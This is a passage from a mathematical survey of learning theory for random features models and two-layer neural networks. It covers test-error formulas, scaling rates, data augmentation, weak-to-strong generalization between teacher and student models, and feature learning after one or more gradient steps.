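bias = Σ_k b_k²ν2²(1 + χκ_k)/(κ_k + ν2)² / (1 − Υ),

variance = τ²Υ/(1 − Υ).

H is the effective number of degrees of freedom. It plays the role that h·d did before. ν2 acts as a ridge penalty on the infinite family of functions u_k. Averaged over samples and first layers, the prediction contains a fraction κ_k/(κ_k + ν2) of the target's k-th component. The network therefore learns the components with κ_k well above ν2 and misses those with κ_k well below it.

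The first two equations combine to give ν1 = λ′/(n − H) and ν2 = Nν1/(N − H), which show where this penalty comes from. The explicit penalty per sample is λ′/n. Having only n samples raises it by a factor of n/(n − H) to ν1, the effective penalty for a given first layer. Having only N units raises it by another factor of N/(N − H) to ν2.

Υ determines how much of the label noise reaches the predictions. The term with χ is the extra error from representing u_k with finitely many random features, and it vanishes as N → ∞.

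### Agreement with the block-matrix formula

For inputs on the sphere, the linear functions of x give d eigenvalues, each equal to μ1²/d. The nonlinear part of the activation gives a long tail of much smaller eigenvalues that add up to μ*². The constant function gives one more eigenvalue, which adds at most 1 to H and can be ignored.

Each tail eigenvalue is far below ν2. It therefore adds about κ_k/ν2 to H and almost nothing to H₂, and the whole tail adds μ*²/ν2 to H. Calling this dx, we get

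H = d(x + g) = dh and H₂ = dg²,

with the same g = ζ²x/(1 + ζ²x) as before. The fixed-point equation turns into the earlier one for x.

Take ReLU units with n = 3d, N = 6d and no ridge. Then H = 3d, x = 2.1449 and g = 0.8551, so H₂ = 0.7312d and ν1/ν2 = 1/2. The formulas give

Υ = 2 × [0.25 + 0.25 × 0.7312/5.2688] = 0.5694,

V = 0.5694/0.4306 = 1.3223,

χν2 = 2.2688/5.2688 = 0.4306,

B = [(1 − g)² + χν2·g(1 − g)]/(1 − Υ) = (0.02099 + 0.05335)/0.4306 = 0.1726.

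These values match B and V in the earlier table for ReLU networks, although one derivation removed rows from a block matrix and d does not appear in the other.

The bias formula also reproduces Mei and Montanari's theorem for the nonlinear part of the target. For a component with κ_k far below ν2, the formula reduces to b_k²/(1 − Υ), which equals b_k²(1 + V). Summing over the tail gives F*²V + F*², so the nonlinear part adds two terms to the error, as in their theorem. Their proof requires the nonlinear part to be random, but here the b_k can be any fixed coefficients.

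For finite d, the eigenvalue version includes the learning of quadratic components, which the proportional limit sets to zero. With d = 100, n = 300 and N = 600, there are 5,049 quadratic functions with eigenvalues near 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, and ν2 is about 4.1 × 10⁻⁴, so the average prediction contains about 4% of each quadratic component. This fraction rises as n and N grow. The formula stays valid for the squared loss even when n and N reach order d², where Wen and colleagues found that plain Gaussian equivalence can fail for other losses.

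### The theorem and its concentration assumption

The error bound used earlier to judge the scatter of simulations was proved for this formula. It is of relative order n^(−1/2) + N^(−1/2), up to logarithms. Because the bound is relative, it remains informative when the test error tends to zero. It applies to each fixed target and allows infinitely many eigenvalues, but it requires a positive penalty and weakens as the penalty shrinks.

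The main assumption concerns the vector with entries √κ_k u_k(x). For every fixed positive semidefinite matrix A, the quadratic form of this vector with A must be close to its mean, and the probability that it deviates by t times its natural scale must fall at least as fast as C·exp(−t/C). The functions v_k of the first-layer weights must satisfy the same condition. This condition restates the leave-one-out step q_i ≈ m as a requirement on the features.

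The sphere model does not strictly satisfy this condition. If A picks out a single k, the condition requires u_k(x)² to have an exponential tail, with the same constant C for every k. For u_k = He_2(x_1), the square grows like x_1⁴, and the probability that it exceeds t falls only like exp(−√t). Defilippis and colleagues expect that Misiakiewicz and Basil Saeed's technique from kernel regression would cover the sphere, but leave that to future work. *Learning between the peaks* (2026), which treats kernel regression on inputs whose variances follow a power law, therefore has to establish a concentration condition of this kind before using the formulas.

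For some inputs, the proof fails and the equations also give wrong predictions. The inputs of two different lengths described earlier have the same eigenvalues as Gaussian inputs, but their test error is larger because their quadratic forms do not concentrate.

Other authors have since adapted the method. *The φ Curve* (2025) derives similar approximations for the squared length of the output weights, and *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026) uses a related concentration condition to study random features in financial forecasting.

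### Estimating the eigenvalues from data

For a real dataset nobody knows the κ_k or b_k. Defilippis and colleagues estimate them from a large pool of M inputs and P first-layer weight vectors, usually 10,000 of each:

1. Compute the M × M matrix with entries Σ_j φ(x_i, θ_j)φ(x_l, θ_j)/(MP).
2. Take its eigenvalues as the κ_k. Scale each eigenvector to squared length M, so that its entries estimate u_k(x_i).
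3. Set b_k = Σ_i y_i u_k(x_i)/M.
4. Solve for ν2 and compute the error.

They applied this to MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothing images) without assuming that anything about the images was Gaussian. They used erf units and training sets of 300 images. For FashionMNIST, they report excellent agreement between the predicted and simulated errors over a range of widths, for several penalties.

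The procedure treats the labels as noiseless. This does little harm, because noise in the pool's labels spreads over all M eigenvectors, most of which have eigenvalues far below ν2. The noise then contributes about τ²(1 + V), which is exactly what it contributes to the error on noisy labels.

A more serious restriction is that the pool must be much larger than the training set. The method is useful for choosing a width or penalty when data are plentiful, or for testing the theory. Someone with only 300 labelled images would do better with generalised cross-validation.

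### Equations for a given data matrix

One can also work with the training inputs themselves instead of their distribution. *A Random Matrix Analysis of Random Fourier Features* (Liao, Couillet and Mahoney, 2020) does this for a network in which each random vector w gives two features, cos⟨w, x⟩ and sin⟨w, x⟩. As N → ∞, the average product of these features at x and x′ converges to the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2).

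The training inputs enter through two n × n matrices, K_cos and K_sin, with entries

exp(−(‖x_i‖² + ‖x_l‖²)/2)·cosh⟨x_i, x_l⟩

and the same with sinh. If the objective is (1/n)Σ(y − f)² plus c times the squared length of the output weights, the equations are

δ_cos = Tr(K_cos Q)/n, δ_sin = Tr(K_sin Q)/n,

Q = [(N/n)(K_cos/(1 + δ_cos) + K_sin/(1 + δ_sin)) + cI]⁻¹.

Q approximates the average resolvent over the random vectors w. The factors 1 + δ correct for the finite width, much as 1 + m corrected for the finite sample in linear regression. As N/n → ∞, both values of δ go to zero, leaving Gaussian kernel regression.

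The interpolation threshold follows in one line. Multiplying Q by its inverse and taking the trace gives

N[δ_cos/(1 + δ_cos) + δ_sin/(1 + δ_sin)] = n − c·Tr Q.

The left-hand side is always below 2N. If 2N < n, then c·Tr Q must stay above n − 2N, so Q grows like 1/c as the penalty vanishes. If 2N > n, Q stays finite. Liao and colleagues show that without a penalty the test error diverges at 2N = n if the test inputs differ enough from the training inputs.

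The equations were tested on telling the digits 3 and 7 apart. With n = 1,000 training images and N between 250 and 2,000 random vectors, the predicted training errors fit the simulations almost perfectly, while those from Gaussian kernel regression were far off, especially for N < n. Another experiment set 2N = n and used noisy copies of the training images as test inputs. The test error equalled the training error as long as the variance of the added noise was below the penalty, and above that it grew in proportion to the noise variance. The peak in test error at 2N = n is therefore a property of predictions on inputs away from the training set.

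Predicting the training error requires almost no assumption on the inputs, since only w is random. Predicting the test error requires inputs that concentrate, but they may come from several classes with different distributions, so inputs of two different lengths could be handled as two classes. The drawbacks are that each iteration inverts an n × n matrix and the prediction applies to only one training set. The eigenvalue formulas can predict the error for any n and N from a single set of eigenvalues, so they are better for studying how the error scales.

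### Error rates and the smallest width

Suppose that the eigenvalues and target coefficients follow power laws,

κ_k = k^(−α) and b_k² = k^(−(1+2αs)),

with α > 1 and s > 0. A larger s means a smoother target, with less of its variance in the small eigenvalues. Defilippis and colleagues derive the rate at which the error falls for any power-law choice of width and penalty. For 1/2 < s < 1, the result can be read off from the formulas above.

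Let k₀ be the number of eigenvalues above ν2, which is also the order of magnitude of H. The target components beyond k₀ are lost, and their variances add up to about k₀^(−2αs). The noise contributes about τ²k₀/n. The term with χ, which comes from the finite width, is about k₀^(1−α)/N. Up to constants,

error ≈ k₀^(−2αs) + k₀^(1−α)/N + τ²k₀/n.

The penalty controls k₀. Balancing the first and last terms gives k₀ = n^(1/(1+2αs)) and an error of order n^(−2αs/(1+2αs)). This is the minimax rate, the best that any method can guarantee over all targets of this smoothness. The middle term does no harm as long as N is at least of order

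n^(1 − α/(1+2αs)).

In 2017, Alessandro Rudi and Lorenzo Rosasco proved that a width of order n^((α−1+2s)/(1+2αs)) is enough, which is larger than the new width for every s between 1/2 and 1. For α = 2, s = 3/4 and a million samples, ignoring constants, the fit should learn about 32 components. The old result requires about 5,600 units and the new one 1,000. Using more than 1,000 units does not improve the rate, and the penalty still has to be chosen correctly.

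For s < 1/2 the smallest width is of order k₀, so the network needs about as many units as it has components to learn. For s > 1 the rate is the same as at s = 1, because ridge regression shrinks even the large components slightly and cannot exploit the extra smoothness. If N ≥ n and the penalty is too small, H is of order n and the noise term stops falling, so more data does not reduce the error.

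### Data augmentation

Practitioners often enlarge a training set with altered copies of its examples, such as rotated or noisy images. The copies depend on the originals, so the equations for independent samples do not apply. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (Morisset, Durmus and Hardy, 2026) derives equations that account for this dependence when only the output layer is trained.

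Suppose the copies of an example x keep its label y, and let m(x) and Λ(x) be the mean and covariance of their features. Averaging the squared error over all possible copies gives

(y − ⟨a, m(x)⟩)² + aᵀΛ(x)a.

The second term is a ridge penalty that differs between directions. If the copies have the right features on average, this is the only change to the objective. Augmentation then helps when the copies vary along directions that carry no information about the label, and hurts when they vary along directions that do. The penalty matrix and the feature covariance generally have different eigenvectors, so eigenvalues alone no longer determine the test error, which depends on the means and covariances of the original and augmented features and labels. The error bound is proportional to n^(−1/2) times the ridge penalty to the power −9/2, so it is weak for small penalties.

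In simulations, Morisset and his co-authors generated the labels with one random deep network and the features with another, so the model could not represent the target exactly. Augmenting the data by replacing random input entries with noise lowered the variance considerably and barely changed the bias, except when the augmentation was extremely strong. Stronger regularisation increases the bias in a correctly specified model, but here the mismatch between features and target had already caused a large bias, and augmentation added little to it.

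They also predicted the central 5 × 5 pixels of MNIST digits from the other 759. Theory and experiment were almost indistinguishable with raw pixels as features, but differed near the peak of the error with a nonlinear feature map. All three kinds of augmentation they tried beat plain ridge regression when data were scarce. That comparison used a single small ridge penalty of 10⁻³, so a larger penalty alone might have achieved part of the gain. The simulations are better evidence, because augmentation helped there at every penalty from 0.01 to 1.

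### Training on another model's labels

In 2023, Collin Burns and co-authors trained GPT-4 on labels produced by a much weaker language model, and GPT-4 outperformed the weaker model. They called this weak-to-strong generalisation. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies it with two random features models, a teacher and a student. The teacher learns from n noisy labels, and the student learns only from the teacher's predictions on m new inputs. Each model has its own ν1 and ν2, and the student's error is a function of all four.

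Under the power laws above, the student can improve on the teacher's rate only if it learns fewer components than the teacher does. Let k_T and k_S be these numbers, with k_S < k_T. The noise that reaches the student then has order

τ²(k_S/n)(1 + k_T/m).

The 1 stands for the noise in the teacher's first k_S components, which the student copies. The other term comes from the noise in the teacher's remaining components, which acts on the student like ordinary label noise and averages out over its m samples.

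A teacher with N ≥ n and too small a penalty has k_T of order n, and its error does not fall as n grows. With m ≥ n and a well-chosen penalty and width, a student of this teacher can still reach the minimax rate for s ≤ 1. Wu and colleagues confirmed this in simulations of a Gaussian linear model with 20,000 eigenvalues. But the best possible rate is the same for student and teacher, so no student improves on the rate of an optimally tuned teacher. The student here corrects for the teacher's badly chosen penalty, which retraining the teacher could also do.

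Improvement is also possible when the teacher's error is mainly bias, even with noiseless labels, but only if s > 1/2 and the student is wider than the teacher. The predictions matched experiments on MNIST. The proven error bound for the student is absolute, not relative, so it covers fewer of the cases where the error tends to zero.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, isolate the effect of width. Their teacher has unlimited noiseless data and N units, so H = N and its error is E_T = Σ_k b_k²ν2/(κ_k + ν2). The student is infinitely wide, and training stops early. It can at best recover the teacher's average prediction, which misses a fraction ν2/(κ_k + ν2) of each component. If the b_k² sum to 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

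student's error ≥ Σ_k b_k²ν2²/(κ_k + ν2)² ≥ E_T².

For ReLU units on the sphere and a target of a single polynomial degree, stopping training at a suitable time achieves this order. With a linear target and N = d², the teacher's error is of order 1/d and the student's is of order 1/d². The result assumes Gaussian equivalence, which Oliveira and Paquette support with simulations.

A student can outperform its teacher even without a penalty or early stopping. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, train linear teachers and students of equal capacity to convergence. The student does better only with an intermediate number of teacher-labelled inputs, because with too few it learns too little of the target and with too many it reproduces the teacher's noise. When they give the student more random features than the teacher, whichever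 the student has fewer of, labelled inputs or features, determines how much of the teacher's error it filters out.

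## After one gradient step on the first layer

With a random first layer and n proportional to d, a network learns only the linear part of its target. One gradient step on the first layer can remove this restriction if the step is large enough, and we can still calculate the test error. The procedure in most papers is to draw both layers at random, take one gradient step on the first layer using n0 samples while the output weights stay fixed, and then fit the output weights by ridge regression on n new samples.

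### Why the gradient is close to rank one

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, worked out what the step does to the weights. Their network is

f(x) = (1/√N) Σ_j a_jσ(⟨w_j, x⟩),

with Gaussian inputs, an activation with μ0 = 0, and vectors w_j of length close to 1 (θ_j/√d in the earlier notation). The initial a_j are Gaussian with variance 1/N, so the output starts near zero and the error on each sample is simply its label. A gradient step on half the mean squared error, with step size η√N, changes w_j to

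w_j + ηa_j · (1/n0) Σ_i y_iσ′(⟨w_j, x_i⟩)x_i.

The average of σ′ over a standard normal variable is μ1. If we replace σ′ by this average, every unit moves along the same vector,

β̂ = (1/n0) Σ_i y_i x_i,

and unit j moves by ημ1a_jβ̂. The matrix of all these moves has rank one and norm of order η. The remainder, which comes from the fluctuations of σ′, differs from unit to unit. Its entries are of order η/N, and a random matrix with such entries has norm of order only η/√N.

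The vector β̂ is a crude estimate of the linear part of the target. Its mean is β, and its squared length is F1² + (F1² + F*² + τ²)d/n0. The squared cosine of its angle with β is therefore

A = F1²/[F1² + (F1² + F*² + τ²)d/n0],

as Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, also state. (Ba and colleagues' printed formula omits τ².) In the running example, with F1² = 1, τ² = 0.5 and n0 = 3d, A is 2/3. A target without a linear part has A = 0, so the step does not find its direction.

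The new first layer is thus a random matrix plus a rank-one term, called a spike. For fixed η, the spike produces a singular value separate from the others only if ημ1‖β̂‖ exceeds ψ1^(1/4). With N = 6d and ReLU units shifted to have mean zero, this requires η > 2.56. At η = 5, the largest singular value is 4.12, while the others extend up to 3.45, and the squared cosine between the corresponding singular vector and β is 0.56. Below the threshold, this cosine goes to zero.

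### A small step

Suppose η stays fixed as N grows. Each a_j is of order 1/√N, so each unit moves only a short distance. The scalar product of two units' weight vectors changes by about 1/N, which is less than its typical size at random initialisation, about 1/√d. The weight vectors therefore remain nearly perpendicular, as Gaussian equivalence requires. Ba and colleagues prove that the equivalence still holds after any fixed number of such steps if the activation is odd and the output weights are fitted on fresh data.

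The test error therefore still can't fall below F*², the error of the best linear function. But it is lower than the random features model's error for any N/d and n/d, provided μ1, F1 and η are not zero, even when the spike is too weak to appear among the singular values. The gain vanishes as N/d → ∞. The exact gain is harder to derive than the original error, because the first layer now depends on β and we can no longer average over all directions of β. Ba and colleagues derive it using the rank-one form of the gradient and operator-valued free probability, the method behind linear pencils.

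Simulations with d = 512, averaged over 50 runs, agree with the formula. In another experiment with η = 0.2, the equivalent Gaussian model also predicted the error in the early phase of a 50-step run. The model can fail when training lasts longer, and the theorem does not allow the number of steps to grow with n.

### A large step

If η grows like √N, each unit moves by a distance of order one. The units then share a sizeable component along β̂, their weight vectors are no longer nearly perpendicular, and Gaussian equivalence fails. Ba and colleagues could not calculate the exact error in this case, but they proved an upper bound. For a target σ*(⟨e, x⟩) with a unit vector e, let

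T = min_r E[(σ*(G₁) − E_{G₂}[σ(rG₁ + G₂)])²],

where G₁ and G₂ are independent standard normal variables. For a bounded activation, a suitable ridge penalty and large enough n/d, the test error is at most

10T + C(√(Td/n) + d/n)

for some constant C.

When the activation and the target are both erf, T is zero at r = √3. The error then falls towards zero like d/n, while no random features model gets below F*² ≈ 0.040. When both are tanh, the error also drops below F*² for large n/d. Because of the factor of 10, the bound proves an advantage only when the activation suits the target.

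Papers that leave out the factor √N describe the same two steps as proportional to √d and to d.

### Where nonlinear learning begins

Moniri and colleagues found where the change between these regimes occurs. Let κ be the projection of x on the direction of β̂, scaled to variance 1. After the step, unit j computes approximately σ(⟨w_j, x⟩ + ημ1a_j‖β̂‖κ). Expanding in powers of the shift gives terms proportional to (ηa_j)^k κ^k. Over all N units and n samples, the k-th term forms a rank-one matrix with norm of order

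√n · η^k N^(−(k−1)/2).

The original feature matrix has norm of order √n, so the k-th term dominates once η grows faster than N^((k−1)/(2k)). The exponent is 0, 1/4, 1/3 and 3/8 for k = 1, 2, 3 and 4, and approaches 1/2 as k grows.

| Growth of η | Functions of κ added to the features | Effect on the fit |
|---|---|---|
| constant | κ, with bounded strength | better linear fit |
| between 1 and N^(1/4) | κ | better linear fit, gain independent of η |
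| between N^(1/4) and N^(1/3) | κ, κ² | part of the quadratic component too |
| between N^(1/3) and N^(3/8) | κ, κ², κ³ | part of the cubic component too |
| √N | no fixed maximum degree | general nonlinear functions of κ |

The quadratic part becomes learnable once η exceeds the order of N^(1/4), which is well below √N. The cases exactly at the intermediate boundaries are still open.

There is a simple way to get the error in the second row. Because the spike is so strong, tiny output weights are enough to produce any multiple of κ, so the ridge penalty on this feature is negligible. The fit learns the part of the target along β̂ without error in the limit, and the random features have to handle the rest. The test error becomes

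(1 − A)F1²·B + (F*² + τ²)V + F*²,

with the same B and V as before. In the running example with N = 2n and no ridge penalty, it falls from 0.834 to 0.719.

In the third row, the model can also use κ² freely. The quadratic part of the target has variance F2² and correlation A with the quadratic part of κ². The fit recovers a variance of (2/3)A²F2², and subtracting this from F*² in the formula gives the new error. The factor is 2/3 because the model has no intercept to absorb the mean of κ². With an intercept, it would be 1. The same reasoning reproduces Moniri and colleagues' formulas for the training objective.

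The experiment compared two targets, v plus noise of variance 1 and v + (v² − 1)/√2 without noise, where v = ⟨e, x⟩. A random features model has the same error on both when the error is measured on noisy labels. With n = 1,000, N = 500 and d = 300, the errors on the two targets matched for small gradient steps and differed for larger ones, as predicted. Since A = 0.625, the network should recover only 26% of the quadratic term's variance. The boundaries are not sharp at this size, because n^(1/4) = 5.6 and n^(1/3) = 10 are close together.

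### Spiked random features

Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*, calculated the error for the large step. They start with all output weights equal, so every unit receives the same shift. If s is the common value of ηa_j and v = β̂/‖β̂‖, they replace the new weight vectors by

√c·w̃_j + rv,

where the w̃_j are random unit vectors and

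r = sμ1‖β̂‖,

c = 1 + s²E[(σ′(G) − μ1)²]E[y²]d/n0.

This is the spiked random features model. Here r is the strength of the spike, and c accounts for the remainder of the gradient, which has a small norm as a matrix but noticeably lengthens each weight vector when the step is this large.

Unit j now applies σ to √c⟨w̃_j, x⟩ + rκ. For a given κ, Gaussian equivalence applies to the shifted activation, so the feature becomes

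μ0(κ) + μ1(κ)⟨w̃_j, x⟩ + μ*(κ)z_j,

with independent standard normal z_j. This is a conditional Gaussian model, which keeps κ as it is and replaces everything else. The three constants of the activation have turned into functions:

μ0(κ) = E[σ(√c·G + rκ)],

μ1(κ) = E[Gσ(√c·G + rκ)],

μ*(κ)² = E[σ(√c·G + rκ)²] − μ0(κ)² − μ1(κ)².

The output needs more overlaps than before. Let u be the coordinate of x along the part of β perpendicular to v, scaled to variance 1. Three numbers describe the systematic part of the output:

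- m = Σ_j a_j/√N, the coefficient of μ0(κ);
- m_v, the overlap of the output's linear part with the spike;
- m_u, its overlap with the direction of u.

With q_u for the variance of the linear part perpendicular to the spike and q_w for the mean squared output weight, the test error is

E[(σ*(√A·κ + √(1−A)·u) − mμ0(κ) − m_vκμ1(κ) − m_uuμ1(κ))²] + E[μ1(κ)²](q_u − m_u²) + E[μ*(κ)²]q_w.

In the fixed-point equations, the main change is that a sample's influence on its own prediction depends on κ. The number γ from the overlap equations becomes γ(κ) = μ1(κ)²V_s + μ*(κ)²V_w, and

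V̂_s = ψ2E[μ1(κ)²/(1 + γ(κ))],

V̂_w = (ψ2/ψ1)E[μ*(κ)²/(1 + γ(κ))].

The equations for V_s and V_w in terms of these two variables stay the same. The relation g = ζ²x/(1 + ζ²x) also survives for Gaussian weights, with ζ² replaced by the ratio of the two averages. For the squared loss, one can still solve this part first and then calculate the overlaps with the target. The coefficient m, for example, comes from a least-squares fit in which a sample has weight 1/(1 + γ(κ)):

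m = E[μ0(κ)(σ* − m_vκμ1(κ))/(1 + γ(κ))]/E[μ0(κ)²/(1 + γ(κ))].

Cui and colleagues' printed equations for the two hatted variables contain an extra factor ρ, the length of the component of the target direction β orthogonal to the spike. This looks like a misprint, because it would make both variables zero when the spike is parallel to β.

### Which functions become learnable

As n0/d grows, β̂ aligns with β and only κ matters. No choice of ridge penalty then brings the error below that of the best combination of two functions, μ0(κ) and κμ1(κ). The best penalty does at least as well as the best multiple of μ0(κ) alone. For erf units, the two functions are

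erf(rκ/√3) and, up to a constant, κ·exp(−r²κ²/3).

The first is an S-shaped curve, and the second rises and then returns to zero. Changing the step size changes r, which stretches or compresses both curves. At r = √3, the first is exactly erf(κ), which explains the zero in Ba and colleagues' bound.

If the initial output weights take k different values, the units receive k different shifts, and the network generally has 2k functions to combine. In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features*, Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2024) compared one, two and four values using ReLU units and a tanh target. The error was considerably lower with two or four values than with one, as the theory predicts.

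The network can also learn some functions that involve other directions, such as a function of κ times another coordinate, because μ1(κ) multiplies a linear function of x. Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) give two examples in *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time*. For the target x_1 + x_1x_2, the step finds only the direction of x_1, but the network then also learns the product, provided the activation is not odd (the product is an even function). For x_1 + x_2x_3, the step does not help with the product. They prove that a single step with n0 proportional to d finds only one direction, and that finding several takes at least order d² samples.

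### How accurate the spiked model is

Cui and colleagues compared their equations with networks trained with one gradient step on the first layer, at d = 2,000 and averaged over five runs. They used tanh units with tanh and sine targets, and the equations closely matched the results at every n0/d they tried. The sine target has a variance of 0.432, and the best linear function has an error of 0.064 on it. The error of the random features model stayed well above 0.064, while that of networks with a trained first layer fell below it.

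The derivation uses the replica method and assumes that the remainder of the gradient has no preferred direction. Dandi and colleagues (2024) proved the formula for larger first batches, where n0 grows at least as fast as d^(1+ε) for some ε > 0. The remainder is then negligible and the spike points along β, so c = A = 1. When n0 is only proportional to d, they found that the remainder does have preferred directions. The spiked model is then an approximation, though evidently a good one.

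Their proof covers odd activations and initial output weights that take finitely many values. They leave open the case of Gaussian initial output weights, which Ba and colleagues used and which would turn the k × k matrices in the equations into functions. The proof also gives the spectrum of the features. After a large step, the bulk of the eigenvalues changes shape. In their ReLU example, it spreads out and acquires a longer tail. After an intermediate step, the bulk is unchanged and only separate spikes appear.

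### Fresh or reused samples

All these formulas for the test error assume that the output weights are fitted on samples the gradient step has not used. If samples are reused, the leave-one-out argument fails because, even after sample i is removed from the ridge regression, the features of the remaining samples still depend on x_i and y_i through the first layer.

If sample i contributed to β̂, the projection ⟨β̂, x_i⟩ contains the term y_i‖x_i‖²/n0, which is close to y_i d/n0, so the feature includes part of the label. In the running example with n0 = 3d, the projection explains 64% of the label variance on the samples used for the step, but only 44% on new ones. A ridge regression on reused samples will therefore give this feature too much weight, and its residuals will be too small.

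Splitting the data also leaves fewer samples for fitting the output weights. Take a very wide ReLU network without a ridge penalty, the linear target of the running example and 6d samples in total. Using half of the samples for an intermediate step and half for the output weights gives an error of 0.170, while skipping the step and using all of them for the output weights gives 0.090. For a linear target, the samples are better used on the output weights. The step is useful when the target has a large nonlinear part along a direction that β̂ can approximate, because without the step, more data for the output weights would never bring the error below F*².

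Comparisons between a network and the theory should use fresh samples. After a large step, ordinary leave-one-out cross-validation on those samples is a safer way to estimate the error than generalised cross-validation, because γ(κ) varies from sample to sample, as it did for inputs of varying length.

### Two steps and more

Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, analyse a second step when N, n and d are proportional. Let the two step sizes grow like N^α₁ and N^α₂, with both exponents below 1/2. The second gradient contains σ′ at the shifted weights, and expanding it in powers of the first shift gives new directions

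β̂_k = (1/n0) Σ_i y_i⟨β̂, x_i⟩^k x_i.

The k-th direction enters the weights with a strength of order N^(α₂ − k(1/2 − α₁)), so it matters only if k ≤ α₂/(1/2 − α₁). If α₁ + α₂ < 1/2, no new direction appears, and two steps on the same samples amount to one step of their combined size.

Reusing samples can help here. For the target v³ − 3v, which has no linear part, the first step does not recover the true direction, and neither does a second step with fresh samples. With reused samples, ⟨β̂, x_i⟩ contains y_i d/n0, so β̂_2 contains the cube of the label, which correlates with v. The overlap of β̂_2 with the true direction converges to 324(d/n0)². In a simulation with d = 14,000, N = 20,000, n0 = 40,000 and exponents 0.3 and 0.4, the second singular vector of the weights aligned with the true direction when the samples were reused but not when they were fresh. This suggests reusing one batch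 for the steps on the first layer and keeping separate samples for the output weights.

Moniri and Hassani assume that the target is a sum of functions of single directions. Fresh samples are more useful when the target also contains products across directions. Dandi and colleagues (2023) show that repeated large steps, each on a fresh batch of order d samples, can find a new direction at each step if the target is linear in that direction once the earlier ones are known. For the target x_1 + x_1x_2, the first step finds x_1 and the second finds x_2.

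Both papers describe the first layer but not the exact test error. The formulas above give that error only up to one large step, though they extend to less uniform inputs. Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks after One Gradient Step*, treat mixtures of Gaussians whose covariances have a few strong directions. They show that, under certain conditions, replacing the activation with a polynomial of finite degree leaves the training and test errors unchanged. The degree depends on the step size multiplied by the largest eigenvalue of the input covariance, so a strong direction in the data can make up for a smaller step. Their analysis also needs fresh samples for the output weights.

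When a network trains for many steps on one dataset, each step reuses the same samples, so the equations must include the effect of earlier steps. *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (2025) studies gradient descent with very small steps on a fixed training set, after replacing the network's output with a Gaussian process that has the same covariance. In dynamical mean-field theory, which *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reviews, the overlaps become functions of one or more training times. At infinite width, they satisfy self-consistent integro-differential equations, which one can solve numerically by alternating between simulating a single representative neuron and updating the functions.

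## Networks with both layers fully trained

One large gradient step turns the hidden units towards a single direction, which has d components. If every hidden unit must learn its own direction, there are Nd first-layer weights to find. When N is proportional to d, this number is of order d², so n must also be of order d² to give even one sample per weight. Most exact results for this case are for a teacher and student with the same architecture and random teacher weights.

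The Bayes-optimal error is the lowest average error that any method can reach. A student achieves it by averaging its predictions over the posterior, the distribution of the weights given the data, computed with the correct activation function, noise variance and distribution of the teacher's weights. The error that gradient descent or a sampler reaches in reasonable time can be much higher.

In this section the teacher is

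f_d(x) = Σ_j a_jσ(⟨w_j, x⟩),

with Gaussian inputs, weight vectors w_j of length 1, Σ_j a_j² = 1, μ0 = 0 and label noise of variance τ².

### With n proportional to d

If n is only proportional to d, the student can do no better than a linear model. Francesco Camilli, Daria Tieplova, Eleonora Bergamin and Jean Barbier proved this in 2025 for networks of any fixed depth, confirming a conjecture by Hugo Cui, Florent Krzakala and Lenka Zdeborová. The theorem concerns the Bayes-optimal error. It assumes that a random network generates the labels, that the student knows that network's architecture and weight distribution, and that all widths are proportional to d. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues cite this result as their reason for studying larger samples in *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025).

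For two layers, the error follows from the earlier formulas. The teacher's linear part has variance μ1², and its nonlinear part acts as extra label noise of variance μ*². The best estimator is therefore linear ridge regression with r = (μ*² + τ²)/μ1². For centred ReLU units, n = 3d and vanishing label noise, r is 0.363 and the error is 0.036 + 0.091 = 0.127. An infinitely wide random features network with the same activation and no ridge has exactly this effective penalty, 1/ζ², so it reaches the Bayes-optimal error, and training the first layer would not lower it.

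This is consistent with a large gradient step succeeding when n is proportional to d. The target in that case depended on a few directions. This teacher depends on a number of directions proportional to d, and the samples are too few to find them.

### An overlap for each hidden unit

Barbier and colleagues let n/d² and N/d converge to positive constants. For one draw from the posterior, with its units numbered to match the teacher's, q_j is the scalar product of the draw's j-th weight vector with w_j. Here q_j = 0 means that unit j has not been recovered at all, and q_j = 1 means that it has been recovered completely.

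A posterior draw has the same joint distribution with the data as the teacher does. Two draws therefore overlap with each other as much as each overlaps with the teacher. So for the Bayes-optimal prediction, M equals Q, and the error is the variance of the target minus M. The linear regression with F1² = τ² = r = 1 is an example.

As in the discussion of Gaussian equivalence, two hidden units whose weight vectors have scalar product q have the covariance

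c(q) = μ1²q + μ2²q² + μ3²q³ + …

With n of order d², the student learns the linear part of the target perfectly, and we can subtract it from the activation. Suppose that μ2 is also zero, as for odd activations. The error is then

ε = Σ_j a_j²(c(1) − c(q_j)).

The overlaps follow from the free entropy, the average logarithm of the posterior's normalising constant. Barbier and colleagues calculate it with the replica method, as in the logistic case. For Gaussian weights and noise, eliminating the conjugate variables and rescaling leaves the function

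Ω = −(n/d)log(τ² + ε) + Σ_j [q_j + log(1 − q_j)].

The first term increases as the error falls. The second is the price of alignment, because few weight vectors have a large overlap with a given one. The correct overlaps maximise Ω. Setting the derivative with respect to q_j to zero gives

q_j/(1 − q_j) = snr_j·c′(q_j), where snr_j = (n/d)a_j²/(τ² + ε).

By stationarity, the derivative of the maximum of Ω with respect to n/d is −log(τ² + ε), which gives the error directly.

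ReLU and other activations with μ2 ≠ 0 need one more overlap. Their quadratic part depends on the teacher only through the matrix S = Σ_j a_jw_jw_jᵀ, which has about d²/2 different entries. Order d² samples can determine much of S without identifying any w_j. The additional terms in the free entropy describe how well one can recover S, suitably scaled, from √t·S plus a symmetric Gaussian noise matrix. The error of the best such recovery depends only on the eigenvalue density p of the noisy matrix and equals

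(1/t)(1 − (4π²/3)∫p(y)³dy).
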